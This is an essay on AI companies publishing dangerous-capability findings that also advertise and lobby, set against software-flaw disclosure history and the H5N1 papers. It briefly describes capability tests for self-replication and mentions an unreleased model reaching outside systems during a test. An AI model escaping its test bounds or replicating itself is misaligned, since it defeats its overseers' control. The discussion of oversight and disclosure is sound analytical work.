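# Publishing dangerous AI capability findings that also serve as advertising and lobbying

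## How one publication can warn, advertise and lobby

A dangerous-capability finding is a test result or observation that an AI model can do serious harm or help someone do it. Many of these findings come from the companies that build the models, because they have the earliest and fullest access. A company that publishes one warns the public, but it also shows customers and investors how capable its product is and strengthens its standing with lawmakers, who need advice from people who understand the technology. Such a publication is an interested disclosure, which means its publisher gains if readers believe it. It can be accurate, but readers outside the company often cannot tell whether it is. Security researchers and virologists faced the same problem before AI companies did.

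### How a developer tests a model and decides what to publish

Many tests for dangerous abilities look like exams. In a capture-the-flag exercise, a common cybersecurity test, the model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden string of text. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 model scored 27% on such an exercise in August 2025 and that a later model scored 76% that November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes tests in which a model has to find the errors in a biology lab protocol, and others in which it has to install a working copy of itself on another machine without human supervision.

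OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company has been rewriting since August 2026, describes a full procedure for testing models for dangerous capabilities. Testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses a request, because a determined attacker may find a way around refusals. They give it the strongest settings and the best available scaffolding, the software and tools that let a model act. They first run automated tests, each with a score that OpenAI has chosen in advance as a sign of possible danger. "Deep dives" may follow, in which experts try to get harmful help from the model, biologists run laboratory studies or outside evaluators assess it themselves. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model.

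The company then compares the evidence with its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety policies, nine of which used such thresholds. The most common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research.

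OpenAI has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. A model at the High level makes existing kinds of severe harm significantly easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level introduces new kinds of threat. One way a model can reach this level in cybersecurity is by being able to find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI must have safeguards in place during the development of a Critical model too.

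OpenAI's statements about its Astra model show how much the wording matters. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical ability. On September 1, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had met the Critical threshold. The August statement described the limits of the evidence at that point, so a reader who took "cannot rule out" to mean "can" went further than the company had.

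Developers usually publish results like these in a system card, a document that covers a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Companies use the label loosely. *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that OpenAI's card for GPT-5 covered a product that combined several models with a router that chose between them, while the cards from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, cover abilities, safety tests and release decisions. Every three to six months, Anthropic also publishes a risk report, in which it explains whether it thinks the benefits of its models justify the remaining risk.

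The companies decide for themselves most of what they publish. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the process. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer approve each risk report. Both companies allow themselves to redact material, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety. Anthropic promises to disclose each redaction, and to bring in an outside reviewer when a report covers a highly capable model and the redactions would prevent outsiders from judging the report's conclusions.

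Laws have begun to limit this discretion. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May to show how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. But California's law lets each developer define its own thresholds.

### One finding, five readers

In an invented example, a company announces that its new model can find flaws in banking software and that it found several serious ones in testing.

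A defender, such as a bank's head of security, reads this as a call to act. If this model can find such flaws, others probably will before long, so the bank should find and repair its own first. But to act on the announcement, she needs to know which product has the flaw, which versions are affected, and whether a repair exists, and it provides little of that information.

A customer can read the warning as a product description. Finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder means to repair it or exploit it, so a tool that could help attackers could also help a bank's own programmers. There is a market for such tools. Two months after OpenAI declared Astra's cyber ability Critical, OpenAI's *Safety* news page carried an entry for GPT-6 Cyber, a cybersecurity agent, under the label "Product".

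To investors, the announcement suggests that the company is ahead of its rivals and that banks may soon feel they have to buy from it, but also that delays, lawsuits and new rules could follow. Legislators learn that a private company holds a means of attacking banks, and wonder who ought to control it. Many of the people best placed to advise them work for that company. Even without technical details, attackers learn that the flaws exist and that this kind of tool can find them, which makes the search worth the effort.

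Defenders need the details of a dangerous capability finding, and so does anyone who wants to check the claim, but the same details would help attackers. A company therefore has a good reason to leave them out. The safest version to publish is hard to verify, yet it persuades customers, investors and legislators nearly as well as a detailed one.

### Danger as advertising

The most familiar suspicion is that companies advertise a model's ability by publicizing its danger. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that companies that need vast investment must seem to be selling a vastly powerful technology, and that a technology able to end civilization can presumably handle office email. He sees the warnings as part of the sale, "intentional or not". Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), calls this "criti-hype",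 a term coined by Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype".

Both essays are about predictions of human extinction, but the argument is, if anything, stronger for a test result. A bank may well buy software because it finds flaws, while the possibility that software might end the world gives nobody a reason to buy it.

It is less clear that warnings have brought in much money. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) gives a simpler account in which ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and faster development then made people worry. Telling the two accounts apart would require evidence of what buyers and investors did after a particular warning.

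### Distant dangers and present harms

Another charge is that talk of existential risk has once again drawn attention away from harm that AI already does. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, makes this charge in ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, and points to military AI systems that already play a part in killing people.

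Evidence on individuals goes against the charge, in its simple form, that warnings about catastrophe distract from current harms. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) discusses a study by Hoes and Gilardi, which found that stories about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms. The amount people worry does not seem to be fixed, but regulators' time and research money are closer to fixed, and the review leaves open how such stories affect them.

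Company policies do steer attention toward very large harms. OpenAI reserves its framework for "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so any finding that a model has crossed one of the framework's thresholds will concern harm on that scale. In 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework because the risk did not fit this definition, and it now handles persuasion through other policies. *Brainrot* (2026), which argues that regulators overlook deskilling and addiction, describes current priorities in AI safety as resting partly on corporate-led initiatives.

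Still, the charge fits some findings badly. If a model can break into banks this year, the danger is not a distant one.

### Rules that hurt rivals

Companies may also warn of danger to win rules that their competitors cannot afford. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it should restrain. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) explains that an industry has more money than the scattered public and more at stake in each rule, so over time the rules drift toward what the industry prefers. The problem is worse when technology changes fast or the regulator knows less than the firms. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stresses that capture can happen without corruption.

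In the banking example, suppose the announcement leads to a law requiring months of security testing before any release. The announcing company already employs testers. A small rival would have to hire its own, and might give up instead.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company safety frameworks became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic also openly requires some of its risk reports to combine warning with lobbying. If it finds that the risk from AI across the industry is high, and defends going ahead partly by comparing itself with other developers, its report must describe what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

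It is harder to say whether this amounts to regulatory capture. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, and Anthropic recommends sparing smaller ones unnecessary burdens. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* observes that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules rather than sought new ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, has dismissed calls for a slowdown as fearmongering by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In answer to the Associated Press, Anthropic said it has called for regulation for years. This suggests its position has been consistent but doesn't show who would benefit from the rules.

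### The opposite worry

A company may also prefer to keep a danger quiet, because admitting it brings delays and added expense. Under OpenAI's framework, the company must halt further development of a model that reaches the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI announced its doubts about Astra, it paused those internal uses of the model that did not yet meet its new security requirements. Later that month Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI had also paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. The threshold finding did not cause all of the delays and expense, since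 an unreleased model had also reached outside systems during a test.

The company that sets the threshold, designs the test and grades the answers also bears the consequences if its model exceeds it. Anthropic concedes that safety work can be "at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which the company disputes. Even if the team was reorganized, that would be weak evidence that anyone had suppressed a result.

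Some underestimation of risk has nothing to do with incentives. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes most AI risk evaluations as tending to underestimate the worst case, and testers can fail to bring out an ability the model has. A reassuring system card may reflect a harmless model, a weak test or a company reluctant to report danger, and outsiders can't tell which from the card.

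A company can both exaggerate danger and conceal it. It has more reason to play down a specific finding that crosses a threshold than a general warning, because the finding commits it to delay and expense while the warning commits it to very little.

### Truth, effect and motive

People arguing about these publications tend to confuse whether the finding is true, whether it helps its publisher, and why the publisher released it. Each question needs different evidence. The finding is true if the flaws exist, regardless of why the company published it or how sincerely its staff believed it. Outside researchers can confirm it by running the model on the same banking software and finding the same flaws. Contracts, share prices and statutes are evidence of the publication's effect, even when nobody knows what the publisher intended. Establishing motive usually takes an internal document or testimony,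 and without either, both flattering and cynical explanations remain unproven.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt". Coxon was describing his motive and Serazio replied about the effect, so both men may be right. Seymour goes further and accepts that Coxon believes what he says, but still calls the result hype.

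Four questions help to keep the evidence in order when a company publishes a finding of this kind.

- What did it find? The answer should give the task, the conditions and the amount of human help, and should separate what the model did from what the company could not rule out.
- Who could check it? The best answer is independent confirmation, a check by someone who does not gain from the result and whose access does not depend on it. Many arrangements fall somewhere short of that. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company announced in November 2026 that METR and three other outside groups would evaluate its models and safeguards on site. They can see more than the public can, but OpenAI grants the access, and a reader would want to know whether it would survive an unwelcome result.
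- What did the publisher gain or lose? Sales, investment and political influence count here, and so do delays, computing costs and damage to its reputation.
- What followed? Someone may have repaired the flaws or exploited them, later tests may have overturned the finding, and lawmakers may have acted. The order of events can mislead, since a law that passes after a warning may have been in draft long before it.

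## Software security and its rules for publishing flaws

Nearly every large program contains mistakes that an attacker could use, and people outside the company that made it find many of them. Publishing the details helps attackers as well as defenders, as in the banking example, but if the finders keep quiet, users stay exposed to anyone else who finds the same mistake. Security researchers have argued over what to do since the 1980s, and AI companies have adopted many of the rules that resulted.

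### From secrecy to coordinated disclosure

At first, people who found a software flaw told its maker privately and waited. *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure* (Schneier, 2001) describes how this worked after 1988, when the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened as a clearing house for flaws. CERT/CC checked each report, alerted the maker and published the details only once a fix existed, so makers had little reason to hurry. Some makers threatened researchers who wanted to go public, and many flaws went unfixed for years.

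Frustrated researchers turned to full disclosure, which means publishing everything about a flaw to everyone at once, often on mailing lists such as Bugtraq. Critics predicted chaos, but after six years the internet had not collapsed, according to a defense of the practice in USENIX (1999).

As a compromise, CERT/CC (2000) then announced that from October 9 it would publish every flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not the maker had a fix. It allowed exceptions, such as when attackers were already using a flaw or the fix required changing an established standard. According to Government Technology, it still refused to publish exploits, the working code that shows how to use a flaw. The 45-day period remains in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

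A year later, after five computer worms had done billions of dollars of damage, Microsoft's head of security response attacked full disclosure in *It's Time to End Information Anarchy* (Culp, 2001). Culp pointed out that every worm used a flaw for which someone had published step-by-step instructions, and that some reused the published code and file names. He argued that administrators don't need to know how a flaw works to install a patch, and that publication hadn't spurred them to act, since few people had installed the patches even though some had been available for as long as a year. Culp's account is good evidence that the worms' creators used the published instructions, but weaker evidence that secrecy would have stopped them, because a skilled attacker can often work out a flaw by studying the patch.

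Schneier answered with what he called the window of exposure. He imagined a graph of the danger from a flaw over time, with the total harm as the area under the curve. Publication raises the curve, because more attackers know about the flaw, but also shortens it, because the maker hurries to fix it. In an invented example, a secret flaw with a danger of 1 per day that stays open for 300 days does a total harm of 300. A published flaw with a danger of 6 per day does a total harm of 180 if the maker fixes it in 30 days, and 360 if the fix takes 60. Whether to publish therefore depends on how much faster makers patch under pressure, which is an empirical question.

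Schneier also insisted that researchers publish details. If a researcher describes a flaw only vaguely, the software's maker can deny that it exists, and if the researcher leaves out the code, the maker can call the attack theoretical. Demonstration code also lets outsiders check whether a patch works. But Schneier wanted makers to have a few weeks' notice and condemned the release of easy-to-use attack tools, so his views and Culp's were closer than their language suggested. Both also had a commercial interest in the outcome, since Culp's employer, Microsoft, sold some of the software that the worms had attacked, and Schneier was the chief technical officer of a security company.

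In 2010 Microsoft dropped the term "responsible disclosure", which implied that anyone who disclosed flaws differently was irresponsible. Microsoft's *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010) asked finders to report a flaw privately, either to the software's maker or to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, and to wait for a tested fix before publishing the details. Microsoft set no time limit, but most finders who practice coordinated disclosure today publish the details after a set time.

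### What a deadline does

Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for zero-days in the products of Google and other companies, did the most to make 90 days the usual deadline for fixing a flaw before it is published. Before that, its researchers had let makers choose the publication date for over a decade. Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes then took more than six months and that some flaws were never fixed.

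Without a deadline, a maker that puts off a repair saves money while its customers bear the risk. A deadline sets the date when customers, journalists and attackers will all learn of the flaw, so delay hurts the maker too. This works only if makers believe the finder will publish on that date. Project Zero extended its deadline in only ten of 2,103 cases, including Spectre and Meltdown, two families of processor flaws for which it waited 216 days.

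Applying the same deadline to every company also constrains the team that finds the flaws. It can't sell its silence, favor a friendly company or time publication to do the most damage to a rival. This matters for Project Zero because Google competes with many of the companies whose products the team examines. The team says it treats Google's own products the same way.

Because of deadlines, some makers have fixed flaws reported by Project Zero before flaws reported without a deadline, regardless of which were more serious. When a maker misses the deadline, attackers can read a description of a flaw that hasn't been fixed. By July 2025 this had happened with 95 of 2,131 flaws, or about 4.5%. Project Zero argued that each report usually covers only one of several steps needed for an attack, and that anyone able to supply the other steps could probably find flaws without help.

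Project Zero has changed its rule several times. In 2020 it published the details on day 90 even if the maker had fixed the flaw earlier, hoping that makers would release patches quickly to give users time to install them. Willis (2021) reported that patches had not come noticeably faster and that makers still worried about users who had not updated. The team therefore adopted a "90+30" rule, under which a maker had 90 days to fix a flaw and users then had 30 days to install the fix before Project Zero published the details. The table shows when Project Zero publishes under each rule, counting from its report to the maker and excluding grace periods.

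| Rule | Fix on day 20 | Fix on day 80 | No fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full 90 (2020, and again from November 13, 2026) | Day 90 | Day 90 | Day 90 |
| 90+30 (2021 to November 2026) | Day 50 | Day 110 | Day 90 |
| Full 60 (from February 2, 2027) | Day 60 | Day 60 | Day 60 |
| Full 30 (from January 3, 2028) | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 |

AI prompted the latest changes. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately, so keeping quiet for another 30 days protects nobody. Other people are also more likely to find the same flaw while the software's maker is still working on it. The Decoder reports that in spring 2026 a researcher agreed on five days of secrecy with Linux distributors, but others who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability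 disclosure policy timelines* (2026) gives the same reason for cutting the company's disclosure deadline from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

Software makers told Project Zero that suddenly shortening the deadline could backfire. Companies unable to meet the new deadline might stop trying, and attackers would learn of more unfixed flaws. The team therefore chose to shorten the deadline in steps.

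### Announcing that a flaw exists

In July 2025 Project Zero also began announcing each discovery about a week after reporting it. The notice names the maker and the product, and gives the dates of the report and the deadline. For example, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* list shows that the team reported a flaw in Apple's macOS Frameworks on October 30, 2026, with a deadline of January 28, 2027, but the list doesn't describe the flaw.

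Willis (2025) explains the reason for early notices. A chip company may fix its driver quickly, but a phone's owner is safe only once the phone's maker has put the new driver into an update and the owner has installed it. An early notice prompts the phone's maker to ask the chip company about the coming fix. Willis expected the notices to give attackers no material help, since any complex system has flaws.

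Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, liked the added pressure but worried that a notice that doesn't say how severe a flaw is could cause panic. He also objected that Google is not neutral, because it benefits when people lose confidence in its competitors' products.

Readers can only take the danger described in an early notice on trust, as with the AI company's announcement about banking software in the invented example. But Project Zero's readers know the date when they can examine it, and the team has a public record of keeping such dates.

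### Whether disclosure speeds up patching

The best-known study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang, 2010), used American records of flaws from the early 2000s. It found that disclosing a flaw made the software's maker nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment.

The result depends heavily on the statistical model. In the raw data, publicly disclosed flaws stayed unpatched longer than privately reported ones. *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016), a blog post that reanalyzes the data, suggests that this is because finders tend to report the most dangerous flaws privately and makers fix those first. After adjusting for severity and other factors, the post concludes that makers took about 35% longer to patch privately reported flaws than public ones, or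 63% longer in a revised model.

But the post's interpretation of its first model seems wrong. The model estimates how quickly patches arrive, so its average factor of 1.35 for private reports means those patches came sooner. The model also explains little of the variation between flaws. The reanalysis therefore does not support the original finding, but is too weak to overturn it.

Schoen (2022) gives more recent figures from Project Zero itself. Of 376 flaws that the team reported between 2019 and 2021, makers had fixed 351. The average time to a fix fell from 67 days for flaws reported in 2019 to 54 for 2020 and 52 for 2021. Changes in which makers received the reports explain only part of the fall. If each group of makers had received the same share of reports every year as in 2019, the averages would have been 67, 58 and 53 days.

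Still, the 90-day deadline applied to all these flaws, so the figures can't show what would have happened without one. Schoen also warns that makers may give Project Zero's reports special treatment because they trust the team and know it will publish. The evidence that deadlines work is therefore mostly Project Zero's comparison with the years before it set them. It is suggestive, but it comes from the team whose policy it supports, and makers may have become faster for other reasons.

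### Proving knowledge without revealing it

Someone who finds a flaw may want to prove, while it is still secret, that the claim is real or that they found it first. Galileo announced his early observations of Saturn as an anagram, which he could unscramble later if anyone challenged his priority. Security researchers publish a cryptographic hash instead.

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Recovering the file from its hash is not feasible. A dishonest finder also can't prepare two reports with the same hash and later reveal whichever is convenient, because finding such a pair by brute force would take around 2^128 attempts.

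To commit to a report, the finder adds a long random number to it, computes the hash of the two together and publishes the result:

commitment = SHA-256(random number + report)

Once the maker has released a patch, the finder publishes the report and the random number. Anyone can run the same calculation and check that the two strings match. Without the random number, an attacker who suspected that the report was a short sentence naming a product and a type of flaw could guess it by hashing thousands of such sentences and looking for a match.

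A match proves that the finder had written that exact report by the time the hash appeared, but not that the report is correct. A finder could also publish hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the one that proved correct, so readers should count the hashes whose reports remain unpublished. In 2026, Anthropic published such hashes for unpatched flaws that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found. Outsiders can't test those reports until the company publishes them.

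### How Heartbleed got a logo

Publishing a flaw has long brought the finder attention. In 2001 Schneier called it "a play for publicity" and complained about companies that published flaws to sell their own products. But he added that "a non-altruistic motive does not mean that the information is bad". He also noted that an attack tool and a product could differ very little. L0phtCrack began as a hacker's program for breaking weak passwords, and a later version was sold to administrators for testing passwords.

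Heartbleed made publicity part of how software flaws are disclosed. It was a flaw in OpenSSL, free software that encrypts a large share of web traffic. To check that a connection was still alive, one computer could send another a short message, state its length and ask for it back. OpenSSL did not check the stated length, so an attacker could send a single character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory, including passwords.

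In early 2014, Neel Mehta at Google and engineers at Codenomicon, a Finnish company that sold security-testing tools, independently found the flaw in OpenSSL. Its official identifier was CVE-2014-0160, but Ossi Herrala at Codenomicon named it Heartbleed, and his colleague Leena Snidate drew a bleeding heart as its logo. On April 7, the day OpenSSL released its fix, Codenomicon launched a website with the name, the logo and plain answers to common questions.

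Codenomicon benefited from the branding, but the danger was real and anyone could check it. Free tests for the flaw appeared within hours. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, doubted that attackers could use the flaw to steal a server's private encryption key and invited the public to try on a server it had set up. Several people succeeded, the first within a day. In the days after the announcement, an attacker used the flaw to take about 900 people's social insurance numbers from Canada's tax agency.

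Other finders copied the method for less serious flaws. In March 2016, a company that sold support for the file-sharing program Samba announced a flaw called Badlock, with a logo, three weeks before the patch was due. Once the details were public, many security researchers judged the flaw much less serious than the publicity had implied.

### Betting against St. Jude Medical

In 2016 the security company MedSec examined pacemakers and implantable defibrillators from the major manufacturers and concluded that St. Jude Medical's were especially easy to attack. It took its findings to Muddy Waters, an investment firm known for short selling, without telling St. Jude. Short selling means selling borrowed shares in the hope of buying them back for less, and MedSec's pay depended partly on how well the bet against St. Jude did. MedSec's chief executive, Justine Bone, said she feared that St. Jude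 would otherwise bury the findings.

Muddy Waters published its report on August 25, 2016, and disclosed its position. Threatpost's *Pacemaker Hacking Fears Rise With Critical Research Report* summarized the claim that tens of thousands of devices were open to potentially "catastrophic" attack with relatively little effort. Attackers could get in through the Merlin@home transmitter, a box in the patient's home that communicates with the implant. According to NetSec.News' *FDA Confirms Vulnerabilities in St. Jude Medical Devices*, they could use it to run down the implant's battery, disrupt its pacing or deliver shocks to the heart. In the report, a cardiologist identified as a MedSec board member said he would stop implanting the devices and was advising patients to unplug their transmitters.

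St. Jude's shares fell by as much as 10% that day (Pressman, 2016, *Hacking Report on St. Jude Pacemakers Was Flawed, Researchers Say*) and closed down 5% (Healthcare Innovation, 2016, *Muddy Waters Report*). The company had agreed in April to sell itself to Abbott Laboratories for $25 billion, so it had its own reasons to protect its reputation. It denied the flaws and sued for defamation.

In the first outside check of the short sellers' claims, researchers at the University of Michigan reproduced the error messages that Muddy Waters had presented as signs of a successful "crash attack". They found that a defibrillator gives the same messages when its wires are not properly connected. They concluded that the report's evidence did not prove its claims, but they did not settle whether the flaws existed.

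In October Muddy Waters filed in court a review by the security firm Bishop Fox. TimesLIVE's *Hired experts back claims St. Jude heart devices can be hacked* (2016) reported that Bishop Fox had brought in specialists in cryptography, hardware and wireless communications. Lincoln Daily News quoted their finding that the claims were "by and large, accurate". The defendants had paid for the review, so it was not independent confirmation.

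The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and ICS-CERT, the government's team for industrial cybersecurity, confirmed the flaws in January 2017, according to RAPS, a body for professionals in medical regulation. In August the FDA announced new software for the pacemakers themselves, and ICS-CERT warned that without it a nearby attacker might be able to issue commands to a pacemaker or change its settings. Abbott, which by then owned St. Jude, later settled the lawsuit and released a second patch, according to Medtech Insight's *St. Jude, Short-Seller Wrestle Over Alleged Security Vulnerabilities*.

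Muddy Waters was therefore right that serious flaws existed but wrong about some of its evidence. It also overstated the consequences, predicting that St. Jude might have to recall its devices or stop selling them. Neither had happened by the time the FDA confirmed the flaws. The August 2017 update was classed as a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States, but patients only had to visit a clinic for new software. The FDA had said all along that the benefits of the devices far outweighed the risk. In January 2017 it told patients to keep their transmitters plugged in to receive the patch, which a patient who had unplugged theirs on the cardiologist's advice would have missed.

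### A day's notice for AMD

On March 13, 2018, a little-known Israeli company called CTS Labs announced 13 flaws in AMD processors, one day after telling AMD about them. It gave the flaws names such as Ryzenfall and Masterkey, and published a website, videos and a paper that left out the technical details. CTS Labs said in a disclaimer that it might have a financial interest in the companies it wrote about. On the same day, Viceroy Research, a short seller, published an "obituary" for AMD in which it declared the company's shares worthless. Viceroy said it had received CTS Labs' paper from an anonymous source.

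The flaws were real, though many researchers took the disclosure for a stock manipulation scheme. Dan Guido, whose company Trail of Bits had been paid to review the full technical report before publication, confirmed that the attack code worked. AMD confirmed the flaws within about a week.

It also pointed out that an attacker needed administrator rights to use any of the flaws, which the publicity had obscured. Someone with those rights already controls the computer. The flaws could still make an intrusion worse, because an attacker could hide in a part of the processor that security software doesn't inspect and remain there after the operating system was reinstalled. They were worth fixing, and AMD promised updates within weeks. But they were no reason to expect the company to fail, and investors didn't expect it to, since AMD's share price hardly moved that day.

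CTS Labs' chief technology officer, Ilia Luk-Zilberman, defended the short notice in an open letter. He argued that a 90-day wait leaves customers ignorant while the maker decides what to tell them, and that finders should announce a flaw and its impact on the first day but withhold the technical details. Project Zero's 2025 notices are similar, but they leave out the impact, appear about a week after the maker is told, and commit Project Zero to publishing the evidence. CTS Labs described the impact in dramatic terms and gave no date when the public could check its claims. Luk-Zilberman conceded that he should have had several outside reviewers confirm the findings before going public.

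### What carries over to AI

When an AI model finds a flaw in a browser or an operating system, the existing rules apply with little change, because the software's owner can write a patch and a researcher can run the proof without access to the model that found the flaw. The difficulty is the number of flaws. Silvanovich writes that Project Zero now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan from OpenAI for handling such flaws, in which the software's maintainers decide who learns of them first.

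No company can release an update that fixes a dangerous ability in the model itself, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, block accounts or keep the model private, but none of this removes the ability from a competitor's model or from copies that people have already downloaded. A 90-day delay might give governments or hospitals time to prepare, but there would still be no fix when it ended.

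Jailbreaks, which get a model to ignore its safeguards, fall somewhere in between. An outsider can find and report one, and the developer can often block it. But *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about disclosure rules, observes that developers still have to decide who assesses such reports and what a disclosure window means when the people affected are "every API consumer", that is, every customer whose software calls the model.

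AI capability findings are also harder to prove than software flaws. Anyone with a web server could test for Heartbleed, and Cloudflare's doubts lasted less than a day. To confirm a finding about an unreleased model, an outsider needs the developer's permission, and even then the result may vary with the scaffolding and the number of attempts. A developer could publish a hash of its test questions and results in advance to show that nobody altered them later, but outsiders still could not repeat the test.

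St. Jude and AMD also had strong reason to examine the accusations against them and the technical knowledge to do it. St. Jude fought the accusations in court, which led Muddy Waters to commission a better review than the one it had started with. AMD corrected the exaggeration within a week. When a developer reports that its own model is dangerous, it is making a claim that the accused company would normally contest.

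## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two virologists warned about dangerous viruses they had made themselves. Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who ran laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had each altered the bird flu virus H5N1 so that it spread through the air between ferrets, the animals flu researchers use most to predict how a virus will behave in people.

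H5N1 had devastated chicken flocks across Asia, but doctors had confirmed only about 600 human cases, because the virus rarely passes from person to person. More than half of those patients died. Before the two experiments, nobody knew whether H5N1 could adapt to spread among mammals. Scientists call experiments like these gain-of-function research, because they give an organism an ability it lacked.

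### Two votes in four months

Fouchier announced his result in September 2011 at a flu conference in Malta. The conference newspaper quoted him as calling the result "very bad news" and saying the virus was "as efficiently transmitted as the seasonal virus", according to *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (Cohen, 2012). In November he told *Science* that the virus was "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". *The New York Times* called it a "doomsday virus".

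Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the editors saw that the results might help someone make a weapon and asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether to publish. The board is an expert panel that advises the US government, including the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which had funded both experiments.

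In December the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper in full. It wanted the journals to remove the details that someone would need to repeat the work, and to let approved researchers see them privately. Its main reason was that the risk of misuse outweighed the benefit to public health, but it also worried about accidents in laboratories that tried to copy the experiments. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* notes that nobody had previously withheld the results of a publicly funded project at this stage because of the risk of misuse. The board's advice was not binding, but NIH agreed with it and both journals held the papers back, CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* reported. (CIDRAP is an infectious disease center at the University of Minnesota.)

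In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced a 60-day pause in research that made H5N1 spread more easily among mammals. They defended the work as safe and important but said the public debate needed time. According to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, they extended the pause and ended it after a year.

The World Health Organization (WHO) held a two-day meeting on the papers in Geneva that February. Most of the experts there were flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka. *One Study, Two Paths* reports that the meeting led to a letter in which 22 scientists and health officials from 11 countries called for full publication. A few days later the US government asked the NSABB to look at revised versions of both papers.

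The board met again on March 29 and 30, questioned both researchers and received a classified briefing. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. The board voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper, but only after he made some scientific clarifications. According to Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t*, NIH director Francis Collins and health secretary Kathleen Sebelius accepted the new advice in April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

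### Fouchier's two descriptions of the virus

Between the board's two votes, Fouchier began to describe the virus in much less frightening terms. At a public meeting in Washington on February 29, he said that infected ferrets had passed it to three of four animals in neighboring cages, and that those animals were less likely to pass it on than ferrets with seasonal flu. He said it also multiplied more slowly than seasonal flu and reached lower levels in the body. He concluded that it "does not spread yet like a pandemic or seasonal influenza virus", which contradicts the remark attributed to him in Malta.

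He also said that ferrets that caught the virus through the air did not become severely ill, and that only very high doses placed directly in the lungs had killed any. His published paper reported no deaths among ferrets infected through the air. Some journalists had greatly exaggerated the results. Anthony Fauci, whose institute at NIH had funded the experiments, singled out an ABC News report that airborne infection had killed all 40 exposed animals.

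Fauci told Cohen that the revisions were much less about new data than about making sure people understood the old data. If so, Fouchier already had most of the reassuring evidence when he made his alarming statements. He did not respond when *Science* asked him about the discrepancy.

Each description suited his interests when he gave it. In the autumn, a more dangerous virus made his discovery more important, and by February alarm about the virus was keeping his paper out of print. This doesn't show that he chose his words for those reasons, and the conference newspaper may have simplified what he said. Fauci had an interest too, since a dangerous virus would have reflected badly on his institute, which had paid for the research.

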